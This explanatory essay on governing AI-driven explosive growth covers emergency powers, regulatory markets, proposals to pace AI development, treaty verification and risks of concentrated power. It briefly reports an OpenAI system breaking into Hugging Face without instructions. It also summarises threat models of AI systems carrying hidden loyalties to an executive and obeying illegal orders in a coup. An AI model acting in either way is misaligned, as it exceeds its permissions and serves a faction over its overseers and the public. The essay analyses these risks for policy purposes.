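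An expiry date protects little if the official who holds the power can renew it alone. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration lapses after a year by default, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, but a president can continue it by publishing a notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists an emergency over Iran that President Carter declared in November 1979 and President Trump renewed in November 2025. The emergency that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 was renewed in August 2025. Requiring a vote of Congress for each renewal would at least mean that somebody had to defend it.

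Explosive growth would make the length of the term harder to choose. If technology advanced ten times faster, a legislature would have to renew the power about every five weeks to keep the control it now gets from a one-year term. Members voting that often on dozens of agencies would soon stop reading what they were renewing. A longer term might work better if a minority of members could force an early vote, because members could then focus on the powers that somebody objects to.

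### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers must buy regulation from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government audits them and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

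The scheme would save time because the legislature would decide only what changes least, such as the acceptable accident rate. That rate might stand for years while the methods of achieving it changed every month, and a private regulator could pay for the engineers and computing power needed to keep up. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a similar but voluntary scheme in which private bodies would certify AI systems and the developers of certified systems would gain some legal protection.

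Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by policing the regulators, so it would still need enough expertise to recognise bad regulation. It would also need outcomes it can measure. Self-driving cars have enough accidents for an auditor to compare two regulators within a year. But if the goal is that no AI system helps anyone make a biological weapon, the best and worst regulators may both have perfect records until the first disaster. Regulatory markets therefore suit frequent, moderate harms much better than rare catastrophes.

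### Finding out what the public wants

Governments usually learn what the public wants through elections years apart, or consultations that mostly attract organised interests. A citizens' assembly is quicker than waiting for an election and more representative than a consultation, because organisers select ordinary people much as they would select a jury. Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 members, who spent five weekends on the subject between November 2016 and April 2017. After they made their recommendations, parliamentary scrutiny, drafting and the campaign took until the referendum in May 2018, more than twice as long as the assembly's own work on the subject.

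Polis, an online platform, can involve thousands of people at once. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to one another, which removes most of the reward for quarrelling. The software groups people who vote alike, then highlights statements that win support in every group. Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to find common ground on regulating Uber. Finnveden notes that Anthropic also used it when considering what principles its AI should follow.

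AI can take over part of a mediator's work too. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with more than 5,000 people in Britain in a 2024 study in *Science*. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the likely favourite, collected criticisms and revised the text. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. This is good evidence that AI can find wording people accept, but unlike legislators who bargain over taxes or jobs, the participants did not stand to gain or lose power by agreeing.

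A more radical idea is to skip the discussion. Bullock and colleagues consider "digital twins", models of individual citizens that would predict their views and perhaps vote for them. A twin could answer a thousand questions overnight. But it could answer well only if the citizen already had an opinion, and during explosive growth many questions would concern things nobody had thought about before. Bullock and colleagues also worry that someone could manipulate the twins, that their predictions could be wrong, and that people who delegate their vote may no longer take part in a shared undertaking.

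### When governments have moved fast

Governments sometimes act far more quickly than usual. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Five days later the US Treasury published a three-page rescue plan. The House of Representatives rejected the first bill on 29 September, and a revised one became law on 3 October, 18 days after the failure. Treasury staff had sketched rescue options that spring, which saved time. The House's resistance was useful too. The Treasury's original plan would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions, while the final law released the money in stages and set up outside oversight.

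In March 2020 Congress passed $2.2 trillion of pandemic relief 16 days after the World Health Organization described Covid-19 as a pandemic. This speed made fraud easier, because states paid unemployment claims before they could check them properly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, later estimated fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits at between $100 billion and $135 billion.

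Vaccines took longer, and the time was split much as in the example of the 1,000-day regulation. Moderna designed its vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. US regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December. Testing and manufacturing took up almost all the time in between. Companies overlapped trial stages and began production before they had results, and regulators reviewed the main application in three weeks. Regulators still required that trial participants be observed for a median of two months after their last dose, which faster computers could not have shortened.

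These cases show that much ordinary delay is avoidable. But they had advantages that explosive growth might not offer. Nearly everyone could see the danger, and governments mostly spent money or approved products. Decisions about who may own a robot army, or whether a digital mind may vote, would create permanent winners and losers, and an agreement on them reached in 18 days might not last.

### What emergencies cost

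A government that cannot speed up its normal procedures may suspend them instead. Emergency powers exist because a legislature cannot always respond in time, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. They are meant to last until the danger passes or the legislature catches up, but neither might happen during a decade of explosive growth.

Constitutional limits on these powers have had mixed success. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) studied 853 emergency declarations around the world and judged 115 (13%) unlawful. A 2024 version of the paper distinguishes declaring an emergency without legal grounds, breaking the constitution's rules during it, and prolonging it past its legal limit. Governments broke the rules more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocracies did so more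 often than democracies.

The pandemic reversed that last pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was better. A government that respects the law in normal times evidently may not do so when it faces a sudden, technical and frightening threat, and explosive growth could produce many such threats.

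Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, also found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency, using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, raises the figure to 75%. Part of this correlation may exist because leaders who already want to weaken democracy have a reason to declare emergencies. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

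In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) studied 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries quickly restored their earlier civil liberties. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency, and some countries may never have recovered. Egypt's emergency lasted from 1981 to 2012, according to Good Authority. The journalist Becky Little writes that a US Senate committee found in 1973 that a bank emergency from 1933 was still in force.

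Presidents can also use emergency powers to bypass a legislature that has had time to act and has refused. Goitein, of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on these powers, counts 137 statutory provisions that a US president can use after declaring a national emergency. She argues that Trump's 2019 declaration, which he used to fund a border wall, was the first made expressly to bypass Congress in a policy dispute. Biden later tried to cancel student debt with emergency powers, and the Supreme Court stopped him. Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, and in Goitein's view none was a necessary response to a real emergency.

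Better emergency rules are hard to design because strict and loose rules fail in different ways. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that human rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare. Yet Bjørnskov and colleagues found more unlawful declarations where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because governments in a hurry skip that step. Governments can also avoid the formal procedure by ruling through ordinary executive decrees, as many did in the first wave of the pandemic (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022, *This Time is Different?*). CIDOB (2024), a research centre in Barcelona, recommends that democracies set standards and procedures for emergencies they have not yet experienced. Those rules would need to cover decrees as well as declared emergencies, or a government could choose whichever had fewer checks.

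### The narrow corridor

Faster government can be dangerous even when nobody declares an emergency. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty survives only while the state and society are roughly matched in strength. They call a state that is too weak to keep order or protect rights an absent Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and one that is too strong for society to restrain a despotic Leviathan. Both the state and society keep trying to gain power, so a country stays in the corridor between these two outcomes only if they keep up with each other.

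Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could push a country towards either despotism or a state too weak to govern. They examine the effects on individual decisions, the organisation of government, and democracy as a whole.

For individual decisions, AI makes it cheap to enforce every rule every time. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall its driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Police seldom notice when people do this, but software records each offence. Many laws would become oppressive if officials stopped overlooking trivial breaches. AI might also make decisions fairer. Tax audits, for example, could cover complicated returns that older software cannot handle, instead of concentrating on the simple returns of the poor. But a single model used by many agencies could repeat the same mistake in all of them, and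 nobody can punish a model as they would an official.

Within organisations, AI could replace thousands of officials who each use some judgment with one system that a few people control. Those officials are slow, but they can object, leak or refuse, and an AI that simply obeyed a leader would remove that check on the leader's power. In a democracy, AI could give governments much more information about what citizens want, but whoever runs the system could distort that information.

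AI in private hands could instead make society harder for the state to monitor. Companies and criminals could create false identities and financial arrangements too complicated for officials to follow, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than the state can track. Bullock and colleagues expect a contest between those trying to monitor activity and those trying to hide it. The same government could watch ordinary people closely and still be unable to tax its country's largest companies.

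Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no way to measure how close a country is to either edge. Their remedies include technology that protects privacy, AI whose reasoning people can inspect, local experiments, and organisations in which people keep oversight of AI. Human oversight conflicts with the wish for speed, because a person who must understand and approve each important decision soon becomes the slowest step. Removing that person would also remove the safeguard. Institutions could reserve human approval for decisions that are hard to reverse and let AI handle the rest, with officials checking a sample afterwards.

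### Would slow governments wither?

Samuel Hammond, one of the three authors, had earlier forecast what would happen if the US government hardly adapted. In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he expects slower governments to fragment or shrink to a few core functions. In his scenario for the early 2030s, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so disputes move to private arbitrators whose AI judges decide in an afternoon. Regulators can enforce only a small fraction of their rules, and consumers come to trust private companies that monitor safety automatically. Tax revenue falls as income shifts from wages to capital. Later, people leave public schools and policing for private versions, and after 2040 the United States is a patchwork of small jurisdictions that would otherwise count as a failed state.

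Hammond's main precedent is ride-sharing. In New York, he writes, taxis' share of taxi and ride-sharing trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and much of the industry's regulation passed from a public commission to the companies' own rating systems. But in 2018, after falling years behind, the city reasserted control by capping the number of ride-hailing vehicles and setting minimum pay for drivers. Other regulators had caught up in a similar way on car exhaust. Hammond's forecast holds only if change is too fast for governments to catch up like this.

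Private order also depends on public force more than his scenario allows. An arbitrator's ruling has little effect on a loser who refuses to pay, unless a court will enforce it. A gated city needs someone to recognise its title to the land. Companies that took over these functions completely would have to use force themselves, and an existing state with an army would have strong reason to stop them.

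The historical evidence is mixed. Industrialisation overwhelmed the small governments of the nineteenth century, and Bullock and colleagues describe how states responded with modern bureaucracies, social insurance and labour law, and ended up larger than before. Hammond himself writes that printing first brought civil wars and later stronger nation states. But those adjustments took generations. If change came ten times faster, a government would have to make them within a few terms of office.

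## Slowing the growth down

A government that cannot adapt within a few terms of office could try to get more time. People use "slowing down" to describe several different measures. A pause stops some activity, such as training larger models, for a set period. A cap lets change continue but limits its speed. A condition on release lets developers build what they like, but each product must pass a test before the public can use it. A society could also spread the same change over more years by starting it sooner.

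Suppose that AI would otherwise bring a century's worth of new technology in ten years.

| Measure | How long the century of change takes | Fastest pace, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10 times |
| Two-year pause | 12 years | 10 times |
| Cap at five times today's pace | 20 years | 5 times |
| Six-month test before each release | 10 years, beginning six months late | 10 times |
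| Starting five years sooner and finishing on the same date | 15 years | about 7 times |

A legislature that takes three years to respond to a new technology would face thirty years' worth of change at the fastest pace and fifteen under the cap. After a pause, the figure goes back to thirty, so the value of a pause depends entirely on how much people prepare during it.

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading developers carried on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of 2023. He compares trying to do so to studying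 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

### A ceiling on growth

In his project list for Forethought, Finnveden suggests capping the pace of technological and economic progress at five times that of 2023. World output grew by about 3% that year, so the cap would allow annual growth of around 15%, which doubles an economy every five years. That is half the threshold for explosive growth, but faster than South Korea or Singapore grew in their best periods.

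Such a ceiling would be hard to apply. Output figures arrive months late, and statisticians have no agreed unit for innovation. A world ceiling also doesn't specify which countries have to slow down. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 50% in a year while everyone else grew by 3%, world growth would be just under 15%. The world would stay within the ceiling in that first year even as one country pulled far ahead. The ceiling would therefore have to apply to each country separately, and poor countries would then reasonably ask why they should accept the same limit as rich ones.

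Amodei's narrower version limits how fast AI systems develop improved versions of themselves. This targets the suspected cause of explosive growth and would leave hospitals and factories free to adopt existing AI as fast as they like.

### Asking other nations first

Finnveden also proposes an international norm against being the first to start an intelligence explosion. He argues that whoever starts one may become able to dominate everyone else, so starting one alone would count as a grave violation, much like a first strike in war. A nation could go ahead only if a majority of other nations agreed, or if some company or nation had already started one.

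The second exception could undo the norm, because each side would have a reason to believe that the other had already started, and that belief would be hard to disprove. A rival government that interpreted METR's findings at Anthropic the way Cotra does could already argue that the norm no longer bound it. The requirement for majority consent is also weak, because the few countries able to start an intelligence explosion are among those least likely to let a hundred others vote on their security. They might ask for consent if they could offer the others something in return, such as a binding promise to share power.

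### Tests and waiting periods

Mandatory testing is more familiar, since regulators already require tests of aircraft and medicines. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports Amodei's suggestion that the United States and its adversaries might agree to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body. Such testing can block a dangerous model while letting harmless ones through, but it does little to slow overall growth unless the tests are long or many models fail them. Testing before release also doesn't cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratory, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

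*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) addressed that gap by proposing a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic is testing a 14-day version itself and has delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. If the announcement caused the rise, investors did not expect the delays to cost the company much.

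In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer derisory. He compares the situation to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and writes that Amodei proposes slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the take-off of self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add up to twelve weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because the previous model can go on doing research during each wait. The longer waits that Amodei wants in law would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Häggström's arithmetic is therefore a stronger objection to the voluntary wait than to the proposed law. His deeper objection, which applies to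 both, is that no speed above zero is safe if nobody knows where the edge is.

### Building a lead and spending it

A country or coalition could also try to get far enough ahead of its rivals to have time for caution. A coalition with a nine-month lead could stop for nine months, or work at half speed for eighteen, before a rival advancing at the old pace caught up. In the more hopeful ending of the AI 2027 scenario, the leading American project uses its lead over China in roughly this way to make its systems safer.

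The coalition has to race to build its lead, which encourages its rivals to race too. It can use up the lead only once, and can lose it overnight if someone steals the latest model. Outsiders would have to trust the coalition to use its lead to proceed cautiously rather than to dominate them, and the temptation to dominate would be stronger if a lead in AI tends to grow. Finnveden lists speeding up responsible developers among his project ideas, but warns that it is riskier than the others and that people could easily do harm by accident.

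### Starting sooner

One counterintuitive proposal is to begin the intelligence explosion earlier so that it runs more slowly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). The argument depends on the stock of AI chips growing whether or not anyone has discovered how to automate research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if the discovery came four years later, there would be 39 times as much computing power (2.5⁴), and 39 times as many AI researchers could start work on the first day. If it came earlier, research effort would jump less at first and then grow more gradually as chips were added.

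Altman's argument supports an early start only if chip production cannot be slowed. A limit on chips would shrink the jump without taking away years that governments could use to train staff and pass laws. An early start also may not lower the peak rate of growth, because once AI systems improve one another, growth could start lower and still accelerate to the same top speed. Since 2023 OpenAI has also helped pay for an enormous expansion of computing power, which adds to the stockpile that is the danger in his argument.

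### What inspectors would need to see

An agreement to slow down is worth little unless each party can check that the others are complying. Inspectors would have to locate the large collections of AI chips, find out what they are computing, and satisfy themselves that there are no secret ones. The companies and countries under inspection would want to prove their compliance without revealing their models.

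Yonadav Shavit set out an early scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was helping to train, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would check that the snapshots on a sample of chips matched the record. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

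The scheme suited a time when progress came mainly from very large training runs. Developers now also make much progress by letting finished models reason for longer and by running many small experiments, both of which can look like ordinary commercial use. Better algorithms also weaken any limit on the number of chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a project that needs 27,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in three years.

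Amodei compares a speed limit on AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. One of those agreements, in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, which satellites could count. It failed because both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. A treaty that limited the number of chips could fail in the same way, because better algorithms would let each chip do more.

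Later work therefore combines several kinds of check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But engineers have not yet built many of these devices or tested them against a determined opponent. Finnveden suggests designing chips that can run AI but not train it, and is somewhat encouraged by spies' record of detecting large secret operations. He also raises the possibility of a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, though partners who distrusted one another would worry about leaks and sabotage.

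In 2026 verification advanced most inside companies. Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work permanently in each leading laboratory, with offices, badges and company laptops, as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic has committed to this, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. METR's assessment at Anthropic suggests how precise such evaluators could be. Reasonable estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so even people with unusually good access could not have been certain whether Anthropic was breaking a treaty limit of 1.5. A foreign government would also be unlikely to accept a report from which the company had removed much of the evidence. Inspectors could more easily enforce a rule about a date or a place, such as a 60-day wait or a closed data centre, than a rule about a rate.

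### The case against slowing down

Most opponents of a slowdown argue first that rivals would not take part. If one country slows down and another does not, the careless one may win. Amodei accepts this argument against a full pause. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

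The strength of the objection depends on what each side expects to gain by cheating. If the first country to build superintelligence would control it and dominate the rest, each side has reason to cheat whatever the other does. If that country would probably lose control of it, neither side gains by cheating, and each mainly needs to know that the other understands the danger. Governments that disagree about which case they are in will find it hard to negotiate a treaty. A partial slowdown is easier to defend than a pause, because a country that is ahead can slow down somewhat on its own and stay ahead. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage.

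Slowing down would also delay benefits, and some people would die waiting for them. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If the medicine that AI makes possible would save a tenth of them, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths.

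That is a terrible loss, but the risk that a delay is meant to reduce is also large. In a world of eight billion people, six million lives are equivalent to a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the chance that everyone dies. Someone who thought a year's delay would reduce that chance by one percentage point would accept the delay. This calculation counts only people alive now, and it supports delay only if going slower reduces the risk. The design of the slowdown matters too. Drug trials would still take years even if AI research ran at full speed, and a limit on AI improving AI would still let doctors use existing models.

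A third worry is that rules about speed protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the head of the leading company should decide the pace. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Rivals that agree to hold back their products would ordinarily risk breaking competition law, and Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants would need government support.

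The effect on competition would depend on the details of the rule. Expensive tests burden small firms most. But Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier of what AI can do, so a law in the same form would hold back the leaders and let others catch up. Karpf's objection is about who writes and enforces the rule, and a public regulator with its own experts would partly address it.

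The most serious difficulty with a global limit may be the power needed to enforce it. Someone would have to be able to enter any large data centre in the world and shut it down. Whoever held that power could use it against competitors or political opponents, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification also needs safeguards against abuse. Governments could divide the power, as they do with nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects and reports, but states decide whether to punish violations. Finnveden hopes that better technology could detect a specific forbidden activity without recording anything else about the people being observed.

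Even a well-designed system would become more intrusive with time. As algorithms improved, inspectors who had once watched projects of 27,000 chips would have to watch projects of 1,000, and later perhaps single offices. This is a reason to prefer a limit that expires after a few years, long enough for governments to prepare, over one meant to last for generations.

### Restraint in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, but in September Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that development should slow. Amodei says two things changed his mind about slowing down: the faster pace of AI research since the summer, and an incident in July in which an OpenAI system broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. President Trump, who wants to stay ahead of China, has mostly encouraged the companies to police themselves.

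These declarations did not satisfy critics such as Häggström, who wants development to stop, or Karpf, who does not want the leading company to set the pace.

Others have turned to the courts. On 12 November four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, and the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers, and that the threat has forced the groups to divert money from their other work (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They also quote the companies'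 leaders on the dangers of their own products. The day after the groups filed, the court had not ruled and no defendant had responded. Even a complete victory would bind only these companies, so developers in China could carry on.

One of the four groups, Public Citizen, also claims public support. Its announcement of the suit, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, appears on its website alongside a link to an article headed "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately". That headline comes from an organisation campaigning for a halt, and it doesn't show how many people would still want one if it meant waiting longer for a cancer treatment or letting China take the lead.

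### The cryptography dispute

In late 2026 the US government reportedly tried to slow one narrow line of research, after AI systems had begun to find weaknesses in the encryption that protects banking and private messages. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this work. Under the request, a small team in close contact with the agency would do any further research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that officials feared China might steal the work. He could not establish whether every laboratory had complied. The agency has since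 disputed reports that it requested a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they announced no pause. They also brought forward their own systems' move to the newer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

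The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports disclosing discoveries carefully but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She also argues that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. She has an interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But her argument has some support, since two laboratories found weaknesses independently within months of each other and a third could do the same.

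The officials' reported fear of theft, however, is a reason to pause the research. Nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made, and a thief needs to succeed only once. A pause makes sense if a rival is more likely to steal the discovery than to make it alone, and if defenders use the time to replace the vulnerable codes. If a rival is about to find the weakness anyway, stopping the research mainly deprives defenders of a warning.

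VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, the United States already places conditions on release, under rules that neither Congress nor the courts have had a chance to review.

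## Concentration of power within a country, and the checks on it

A government that controls the strongest AI may also need fewer people to help it rule. Until now, every ruler has depended on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both, and all of these people can refuse. If machines did their jobs, whoever controlled the machines would no longer need their cooperation.

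Refusal to carry out orders helped end martial law in South Korea in 2024. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The troops moved slowly, and one commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag legislators out of the chamber and that he had not obeyed. Less than three hours after the declaration, 190 legislators had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, gave part of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers who did their duty half-heartedly.

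Refusing an order can help even when someone else carries it out. In 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left their posts rather than do it. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the order became widely known, and the House of Representatives soon began an impeachment inquiry.

This check often fails, and many regimes have found enough willing people to commit mass murder. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and the violent ones 26%. One reason they give is that large peaceful movements persuade soldiers and officials to change sides, but a movement facing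 machines would have few soldiers to persuade.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three developments that could help a few people seize control of a state. All three depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as planning, hacking and designing weapons.

One danger is that leaders replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. This could begin without a plot. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during tensions with a rival. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first if they conflict. In some situations, the robots would therefore carry out an illegal order. Because leaders have legitimate authority, a request that machines obey them sounds reasonable, and few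 people would stop to question it in a crisis.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else, most likely a senior executive at the company that developed them. AI systems will increasingly help to develop their successors, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next long before any army or ministry bought a system. Forethought concedes that in 2025 it would have been very hard to do this to a prominent system without anyone noticing, and that detection methods will improve too.

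The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few people can use far stronger AI than everyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, or a government could merge them into one national project. Within a project, executives might restrict others' access to dangerous abilities to protect the public, while keeping full access themselves. Once AI did the research, they would no longer need to give hundreds of engineers the same access.

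These dangers could reinforce one another. An executive with an openly obedient AI workforce could use it to create hidden loyalties elsewhere, and one with exclusive access could keep auditors from finding them. The evidence for each danger differs, and hidden loyalties on this scale are conjecture. Openly loyal workforces are the most likely of the three because they require only continued automation and a badly written procurement contract. They are also the easiest for a legislature to find and forbid.

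### How people have seized power until now

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2010, of which about half succeeded. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that most soldiers care less about who wins than about avoiding a fight with other soldiers, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize broadcasting stations and announce that they are already in charge. Attempts by top commanders, who can make that claim credibly, succeeded about two thirds of the time, while those by the lowest ranks succeeded less than a third of the time. These expectations can also defeat a coup. In February 1981, after armed men had taken Spain's parliament hostage, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to order the army to defend the constitution, and the coup collapsed by the next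 day.

Singh's account suggests that military AI could make coups either easier or harder. Machines loyal to a plotter would keep following orders even if the king opposed the coup on television. But if the machines reliably obeyed the constitution, a plotter who controlled a few battalions could no longer count on bluffing the rest into standing aside. Forethought also imagines an army whose officers all take advice from the same AI system. Someone who gained control of that system could tell every officer at once that the coup had already succeeded.

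Elected leaders who dismantle democracy usually do it gradually. In the sixteen cases Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman studied in *Backsliding* (2021), the leader typically won control of the legislature and used it to weaken the courts, the election authorities and the press. Each step is small and has some legal justification, so opponents have no obvious moment to rally. In Hungary in 2010, Viktor Orbán's party and its ally won 53% of the vote, which gave them two thirds of the seats, enough to write a new constitution on their own. Poland's Law and Justice party never had enough seats to do that. It put loyal judges in the top courts but lost its majority in the 2023 election.

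An elected leader trying to concentrate power needs votes and compliant officials more than soldiers, and AI could help with both. If AI made it easy to enforce every rule, a president could have every opponent's taxes audited and every critical newspaper's permits reviewed. AI could also replace the officials of an electoral commission, whose job includes refusing improper orders. Safeguards on military robots would not prevent any of this. Since elected leaders have more legal means of gaining power than coup plotters do, and attract less suspicion, the civil service may need protection sooner than the army.

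### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and recruits. As AI gets better and cheaper, each company and ministry has good reason to use more of it, and those that hold back lose out to competitors. Eventually institutions no longer need most people and so have less reason to serve them.

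Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken citizens' influence over the state through changes to taxes, security forces and the law. A government that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens' skills and goodwill. Automated police can predict and prevent protests as well as crimes. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may need AI even to find out what their rights are. Elections could continue, and politicians would still vote on bills, but they would rely on AI for advice about which bills to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Life might even improve for a while, with less crime and better services.

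A gradual loss of people's influence, unlike a coup, has no culprit and no date, and remedies for one may not work for the other. AI that refused every illegal order would stop many coups, but not a gradual loss in which every step was legal. Dividing AI among many companies would not stop it either, because competition drives it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, but they write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

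Kulveit and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and it leaves out much of what people would do in response. The August 2026 critique *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. Voters who lost their jobs could still vote to tax AI, limit it or reserve some work for people. Industrial workers won pensions and unemployment insurance in much this way. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country that limited AI would fall behind rivals that did not. That is a serious problem, but it gives voters a reason to act early, while the economy still depends on them.

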